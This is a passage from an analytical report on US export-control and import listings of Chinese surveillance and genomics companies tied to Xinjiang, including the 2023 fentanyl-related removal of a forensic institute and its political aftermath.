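The US Treasury gave a paragraph of reasons for each of the eight companies, more than BIS had given. It said that Yitu had helped to develop face recognition that looks "exclusively for Uyghurs", and that software from a Megvii subsidiary could recognise Uyghurs and send alarms to the authorities. It also said that residents of Xinjiang had to install a desktop version of Meiya Pico's surveillance software in 2018.

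BIS listed Dawning, a supercomputer maker, in June 2019 over military computing, so counts of the Xinjiang listings exclude it. However, the Treasury said that a Dawning subsidiary built the Urumqi Cloud Computing Center, which monitors people in Xinjiang and supports predictive policing.

### December 2022: Tiandy and Iran

The October 2022 chip rules tightened six of the earlier Xinjiang entries but did not change any of the fourteen added in July 2021.

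Two months later BIS listed Tianjin Tiandi Weiye Technologies, a camera maker known as Tiandy, on two grounds. BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) connects Tiandy with repression and surveillance in Xinjiang, and states that it "enabled the procurement of U.S.-origin items" for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces that also helps to suppress protests. BIS did not identify the items, which may have been American chips inside Tiandy's own cameras and recorders or goods it obtained separately for the Guard. Either ground would have been enough for a listing, so leaving Xinjiang would not by itself get Tiandy off the list.

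IPVM's *Tiandy PRC China Surveillance Giant* covers Tiandy's ethnicity detection technology, which can be used to track Uyghurs in public, and its products for use with "tiger chairs", metal chairs in which Chinese police restrain people during interrogation. Tiandy's Chinese website also advertised a platform for supervising police work in Shandong province and projects for the police in Baotou, Hainan and Aba, a largely Tibetan prefecture in Sichuan. These examples show that Tiandy was a regular police supplier, but they are all outside Xinjiang. The specific charge about Xinjiang needs other evidence, which BIS did not publish.

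BIS cited human rights grounds for only one of that day's 36 additions, Tiandy. Thirty concerned military modernisation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022). BIS also listed the memory chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies and two related companies because they might pass goods to organisations already on the list, and it named Huawei and Hikvision as examples. Hikvision had been listed earlier over Xinjiang, so a Xinjiang listing could count against a supplier with no known role there.

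### March 2023: three more BGI companies

On 2 March 2023 BIS listed BGI Research, BGI Tech Solutions (Hongkong) and Forensic Genomics International. In July 2020 it had accused two other BGI companies of carrying out genetic analyses that furthered repression. This time it said that the three companies' collection and analysis of genetic data posed a "significant risk of contributing to monitoring and surveillance by the government of China" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). It added that the Chinese government had used such surveillance to repress ethnic minorities.

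BIS also saw a significant risk that the companies' work would reach China's military programmes. As in December 2020, it did not name Xinjiang. A claim of risk is easier to support than a claim of present conduct, because BIS does not have to show that any of the three companies ever analysed a Uyghur's DNA. It is also harder for a company to rebut, because a clean record does not show what might happen later.

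The evidence of police work is clearest for Forensic Genomics International. In August 2018 it signed a strategic partnership with the police in Xi'an, in central China, and it helped other police bureaus build databases of Y-chromosome profiles, ASPI found. Again, this evidence concerns the national programme, not Xinjiang. BGI Research is a broader scientific organisation, but BIS did not explain how the risk differed between the three.

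BGI denied that it would ever take part in human rights abuses and said its services and research were for civilian and scientific purposes, the Associated Press reported. BGI's stated intentions do not fully settle concerns about risk, because the Chinese government can demand data that a company collected for science. ASPI points to 2019 Chinese regulations that give the state wide powers to use genetic datasets for "public health, national security and the public interest".

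### March 2023: Hikvision's county companies

The second rule took effect on 28 March 2023 and added eleven organisations, including Nicaragua's national police and suppliers to the military government of Burma. Five were in Xinjiang: Luopu Haishi Dingxin, Moyu Haishi, Pishan Haishi Yong'an, Urumqi Haishi Xin'an and Yutian Haishi Meitian, all with "Electronic Technology" in their full names. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2023) does not mention Hikvision, but Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that all five were Hikvision subsidiaries.

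Four of the addresses are in Hotan prefecture, in the south of the region, and the fifth is in Urumqi. Each company was probably set up to carry out one police contract. In 2017 Hikvision won at least five security contracts in Xinjiang worth 1.85 billion yuan, according to Space War's *Chinese firms cash in on Xinjiangs growing police state*. One of them, for 309 million yuan, was in Moyu County. Corporate records show that the Yutian company's registered address was the local police bureau's offices. Kharon's *Chinese Firms Use U.S. Tech in Xinjiang Surveillance* also found that Hikvision owned most of the company.

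Evidence that emerged in 2021 suggested that Hikvision had helped build and operate five large police projects in Xinjiang, as The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) recounts. Ovalbek Turdakun, a Kyrgyz Christian who was detained there for ten months, said that guards watched his cell through Hikvision cameras and gave orders over its loudspeakers. Hikvision disputes that it was involved in human rights abuses. It did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the new listings, according to The Korea Times' *US slaps trade curbs on 5 Chinese firms*.

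The listings extended the restrictions to subsidiaries that BIS had left out when it listed Hikvision in October 2019. The subsidiaries' license terms were also stricter than Hikvision's. BIS would still review license applications to export explosives detectors to Hikvision case by case, but would presume denial if the buyer was the Moyu company. BIS gave no reason for the difference.

### Human rights in the text of the regulation

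The same rule amended section 744.11, the legal basis for most listings. It added "including the foreign policy interest of the protection of human rights throughout the world" after "national security or foreign policy interests of the United States". Wang called this a new criterion. BIS said it was confirming a "longstanding position". The record mostly supports BIS, which had been listing organisations on human rights grounds for more than three years.

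Changji Esquel, a textile company that BIS listed over forced labour in July 2020, sued, arguing that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 did not allow such a listing. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington found that adding human rights violators "falls comfortably within" the Commerce Secretary's powers under the act, which names the protection of human rights among its foreign policy aims. The ruling is a little less conclusive than that phrase suggests, because the company was seeking a preliminary order and had to show that BIS had clearly broken the law. Still, the law firm Crowell & Moring's note *BIS Amends EAR to Include Human Rights Protection* (2023) also treats the authority as one that BIS already had.

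The older precedents BIS cited are less persuasive. Entity List rules from 2012 and 2014 mentioned "export control violations involving abuse of human rights", which means breaches of export law that also involve abuse. That phrase does not clearly cover a Chinese company that sells Chinese cameras to Chinese police without breaking American law.

The amendment therefore made an existing BIS power harder to dispute, without adding a new one. Morrison Foerster's *The Department of Commerce Enhances Focus on Human Rights* (2023) reads it as explicit confirmation that human rights violations can be the sole basis for a listing. BIS added the same words to a neighbouring provision, which lets it tell an exporter that specified goods for a particular customer need a licence. It can use that provision on human rights grounds even when the customer is not on the Entity List.

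## The forensic institute's removal in November 2023, and the listings since then

BIS removed the forensic institute from the Entity List on 16 November 2023 as part of a deal over fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. Drug cartels, many of them in Mexico, make fentanyl from precursor chemicals, and much of the supply comes from China.

### China's complaint and the summit

In June 2022 China's foreign ministry said the listing had "seriously hindered the operation of China's fentanyl monitoring system", according to *US removes Chinese institutions from 'Entity List' over narcotics* (Yu, 2023), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. Reuters reported in *Biden removes sanctions from Chinese institute in push for fentanyl help* (2023) that Qin Gang, then China's ambassador in Washington, made the same point in 2022, calling it "shocking" that the US had sanctioned the institute while complaining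 about Beijing's lack of help on fentanyl.

The complaint had some basis. Drug laboratories use instruments such as mass spectrometers to identify new substances, and the listing made it hard for the institute to buy American ones. But Japanese and European companies make such instruments too, so the listing was probably more an insult and an inconvenience than a complete obstacle. China also had other reasons to withhold cooperation. In August 2022 it suspended counternarcotics talks in protest at US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

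President Biden and President Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. They agreed to resume cooperation against drug trafficking and to set up a working group, according to *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation* (Ching, 2023). The institute's removal from the Entity List took effect on 16 November.

US officials had probably decided on the removal before Biden and Xi met. BIS docket numbers appear to begin with a date, and the one on the removal rule begins with 14 November. At a hearing in January 2024, Representative Young Kim asked Thea Kendler, the assistant commerce secretary responsible, when officials had made the decision. Kendler did not give a date, according to the Office of Rep. Young Kim (2024).

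The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Entity List Removal* (2023) deletes one entry, the forensic institute's. It refers only to a "removal proposal" and a review by the End-User Review Committee, whose vote had to be unanimous. BIS did not find that the institute had stopped the conduct that led to its listing, or that it no longer posed a risk.

BIS gave a fuller explanation in November 2025, when it removed Arrow China Electronics Trading, along with six aliases in the entry of a related Hong Kong company, about a month after listing them. BIS's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) states that they did not pose a significant risk and cites their promises to improve export compliance. That case was unrelated to Xinjiang and began with information that BIS received under the procedure for listed parties' own requests. The 2023 rule does not mention that procedure, so a US government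 department may well have proposed removing the institute.

Chinese state media counted two removals. Yang (2023), in *Two Chinese institutes removed from US 'Entity List'*, named the forensic institute and China's National Narcotics Laboratory. The counts seem to differ because of how the laboratory's address was listed. Yu describes the removal as covering the institute "including the National Narcotics Laboratory address", so the laboratory apparently had no entry of its own, and its address was part of the institute's entry. An exporter with an order for that address would have had to ask whether the institute was the real customer, so the listing could obstruct the laboratory too.

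### The dispute in Washington

Officials defended the removal as a trade. State Department spokesperson Matthew Miller called the listing "a barrier to achieving cooperation" on precursor chemicals. The South China Morning Post's *China ‘not willing’ to cooperate on fentanyl crisis until institute was removed* reports that Matthew Axelrod, the assistant commerce secretary for export enforcement, told a House subcommittee in December 2023 that fentanyl was killing more than 100,000 Americans a year. He added that the US would not trust China to keep its word.

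This argument is serious because if cooperation prevented even 1 per cent of those deaths, it would save about 1,000 lives a year. By comparison, the listing denied one laboratory American goods that it could partly replace from elsewhere, and the Xinjiang police bureaus listed in 2019 stayed on the list. But the argument depends on China doing something it would not have done anyway.

Uyghur advocates doubted that it would. Louisa Greve of the Washington-based Uyghur Human Rights Project said Biden was probably getting "empty promises" and that the deal sent the wrong message about an institute implicated in the involuntary collection of DNA (Reinl, 2023, *China’s Uyghurs slam Biden for selling out the oppressed minority*). Rayhan Asat, a Uyghur human rights lawyer, told Ching that fentanyl was a grave concern but so was the "ongoing genocide against the Uyghurs".

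Four Republican senators, including future vice president J.D. Vance, wanted China to stop the precursor trade before the institute was removed from the list, according to the Office of Sen. Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Blackburn, Britt, Vance Urge Biden Admin to Return China Lab* (2023). The committee needs only a majority vote to relist the institute, so Washington could restore the listing more easily than it had lifted it, which partly answers their objection. But relisting would endanger whatever cooperation had begun, so the threat is less credible.

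Representative Cory Mills worried about the precedent and asked whether the US would take Huawei off the list if China offered to help on climate change. The bargain showed Beijing that it could get a human rights listing lifted by withholding cooperation on another issue.

The committee could instead have removed only the narcotics laboratory's address and kept the rest of the institute on the list. It can modify entries as well as delete them, and it had modified Kuang-Chi's in 2021. Beijing might have rejected such an offer, but BIS has not said whether anyone made one.

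The hardest objection to answer is that the Biden administration produced no evidence that the institute had ended its involvement in abuses. Scott (2025), a Republican senator from Florida, and Representative John Moolenaar raised it in a later letter. They also asserted that the institute still plays a "key role" in Chinese surveillance, but gave no evidence for that.

The public record contains too little about the institute to settle the point, and Kendler told Kim that she could not go beyond that record. According to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, a group that campaigns for trade protection, neither official at the December hearing could say what the institute's abuses had been.

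### What China did about fentanyl

China took its first step the day after the removal, when its narcotics control office warned companies to take care with orders from the US and Mexico for precursor chemicals and tablet presses. The office attached a list of 51 types of precursor that the US controls, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China relations*. The notice also told exporters to beware of "entrapment" by foreign police, but it did not impose a new ban.

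Within a month, Axelrod reported "concrete actions" that had "led to some companies stopping operations", but said it was too early for measurable results. He did not name the companies. A chemical trader that closes can reopen under another name, so counting closures would not have measured the flow of precursors.

The working group first met in Beijing in January 2024. China's controls on three more fentanyl precursors took effect in September 2024. By then the cooperation had produced legal changes, which are harder to reverse than a warning.

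The effect of the removal then became difficult to separate from that of tariffs. In early 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, arguing that Beijing was still not doing enough about fentanyl. He set them at 10 per cent in February, doubled them in March and cut them back to 10 per cent in November after meeting Xi in South Korea. That month China began to require permits for exports of 13 drug-making chemicals to the US, Canada and Mexico. The permit requirement fits tariff pressure better than goodwill over a removal two years earlier.

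American overdose deaths from all drugs fell from about 110,000 in 2023 to about 80,000 in 2024. Chinese controls may have contributed by making fentanyl scarcer or weaker. But the bargain can explain at most part of the fall, because deaths had begun to fall in 2023, before the summit, and the overdose antidote naloxone had become easier to get.

### Attempts to relist the institute

In June 2024 House Republicans introduced a bill to put the institute back on the list. It had 19 co-sponsors, all Republicans, according to AIP's *Confronting CCP Human Rights Abusers Act*. It did not become law, and on 15 May 2025 Republicans introduced new versions in both chambers. The Senate referred its version to its banking committee (U.S. Congress, *Confronting CCP Human Rights Abusers Act*, 2025).

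The bill would direct the Commerce Department to list the institute. The commerce secretary could approve exceptions after proving that the institute has no link to abuses against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim Turkic peoples, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Confronting CCP Human Rights Abusers Act*. That requirement would add the human rights test that BIS left out of its 2023 rule. The group endorses the bill, which was still pending in June 2026.

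BIS can act without a new law, so in August 2025 Scott and Moolenaar wrote to its head, Jeffrey Kessler, asking him to have the committee investigate the institute and list it again. BIS does not appear to have done so, although the party that had attacked the removal was in power by then.

### Additions since 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added two more Chinese surveillance companies to the Entity List on 11 December 2024. It accused Zhejiang Uniview Technologies, a camera maker in Hangzhou, of enabling "high-technology surveillance targeted at the general population, Uyghurs", and members of other minorities. BIS said Beijing Zhongdun Security Technology Group sells products and services that help China's police commit human rights violations, but did not mention Xinjiang or Uyghurs in that company's case.

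Each company's listing has its own sentence of explanation, whereas the nine organisations listed in 2020 shared one. The companies also face stricter licence terms, with a presumption of denial for every item. The same rule added two Russian makers of face recognition software, NtechLab and Tevian, because the Russian government used their products to track peaceful protesters.

Uniview called the decision groundless and said that no US agency had ever investigated it or collected evidence from it, according to Yicai's *US Decision to Blacklist Uniview Is Groundless, Chinese Video Surveillance Firm Says*. This may be true, but it does not answer the charge, because the committee can rely on procurement notices, intelligence or press reports without contacting a company. Uniview's reply shows how little a listed company may know about the case against it.

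The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took the next large action against suppliers in this field on 29 October 2026, when it added BGI Group, BGI Genomics and MGI Tech to the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Entity List, a separate list that covers imports. US customs officers now presume that the companies' goods involve forced labour and stop them at the border unless the importer proves otherwise.

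DHS said the three companies help the Xinjiang government to build and run mass surveillance, using data from genetic material to monitor ethnic minorities, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026). This charge is more direct than the one BIS made in March 2023, which concerned only a risk. DHS was less precise about forced labour, saying the companies were either sourcing materials from Xinjiang or working with its government to recruit or move forced labour, according to Tang's *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations* (2026).

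BGI Group rejected all the allegations and said it "has not engaged in any form of forced labor". MGI Tech said it would seek removal and that the United States accounted for a limited part of its business (Ma, 2026, *3 Chinese genomics companies strongly oppose US blacklisting*).

The import ban and the BIS listings apply to different parts of the group. BIS restricted what five BGI companies could receive but did not list the parent. The DHS ban covered the parent and its two largest businesses, and restricted what they could sell. BGI Group and MGI Tech were also on the Defense Department's June 2026 list of Chinese military companies, which affects federal contracts involving biotechnology, according to Ropes & Gray's *Department of Defense Releases Updated 1260H List That Includes WuXi AppTec* (2026).

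### The subsidiaries rule and the trade truce

In September 2025 BIS tried to close the gap that had let listed companies' subsidiaries buy American goods. Its *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* would automatically apply the same restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties. The rule counts direct and indirect stakes and adds together the shares of different listed owners. If Hikvision held 30 per cent of a contractor in Xinjiang and Dahua held 20 per cent, an exporter would need a licence to supply the contractor, even though neither company controlled it alone.

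Under the rule, BIS would not have had to look for Hikvision's majority-owned county companies one by one, as it did in March 2023. But the rule does not cover a listed company's parent or sister companies unless listed parties own at least half of them, so it would not cover BGI Group just because its subsidiaries are listed.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 under a trade truce with China. Bloomberg's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) describes the delay as one of the Trump administration's key concessions. In exchange, China suspended its new export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

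In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027. According to *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), China extended several of its own suspensions for the same period, including a pause in export controls on 16 American organisations. The rule will take effect again in January unless the United States extends the suspension.

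The truce also seems to have slowed new listings. In 2025 the interagency committee approved adding more than 100 Chinese companies as national security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration was still holding the listings back in June 2026 to avoid friction with Beijing. These were not Xinjiang cases, but a new Xinjiang listing would face the same political obstacle.

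BIS appears to have removed only the forensic institute from among the organisations it added over surveillance or genetic data between 2020 and 2023. In January 2024, Kendler put the number of organisations listed over human rights abuses in Xinjiang at around 100, which would include the forced labour cases.

### Effects on companies and on surveillance

Like DeepGlint, two of the companies that BIS listed in 2020 later floated on the Shanghai stock exchange: CloudWalk in May 2022 and Intellifusion in April 2023. Both lost money before and after BIS listed them, so their losses alone don't show how much the restrictions cost them. A fair estimate would compare them with similar Chinese companies that BIS did not list, because the whole industry also faced the pandemic and tighter local government budgets in those years.

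Licence statistics are also hard to interpret. At the December 2023 hearing, Representative Brian Mast said BIS had denied less than 10 per cent of licences for goods going to Entity List companies over the previous seven months, the Coalition for a Prosperous America reported. The figure covers the whole list, including Huawei. It can also make the controls look lenient because it leaves out exporters who saw a presumption of denial and never applied. Suppose 100 exporters want to supply a listed camera maker, 90 give up, and BIS approves nine of the ten who apply. The denial rate is 10 per cent, but 91 of the 100 sales do not happen.

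American technology continued to appear in Chinese surveillance equipment. The China Project reported in 2023 that Hikvision was still selling cameras that could track Uyghurs, and that these used Nvidia chips. Hikvision might have had the chips in old stock or got them from a foreign factory that the EAR did not cover, so their presence does not prove smuggling.

In September 2025 the Associated Press published an investigation, based partly on leaked emails from a Chinese police contractor, into American companies' role in building China's surveillance systems. Much of the trade it described came before the listings, but it also found that until August 2025 Thermo Fisher's website marketed DNA kits to the Chinese police as designed for the country's population, including Uyghurs and Tibetans. An American supplier generally needs no licence to sell such kits to a police laboratory that is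 not on the Entity List, such as the forensic institute since its removal in November 2023.

Even a listing that badly hurts a company may leave surveillance unchanged. If Hikvision cannot get a part and loses a police contract, the police can give the work to a competitor. Uniview was free to buy American components for five years after BIS listed Hikvision. Cameras already installed also keep working after their maker is listed, and DNA profiles already in the database stay there whether or not the laboratory can buy another sequencer. The restrictions could matter more when equipment wears out or the police want to process much more data, but by then Chinese manufacturers may have replaced the American parts.
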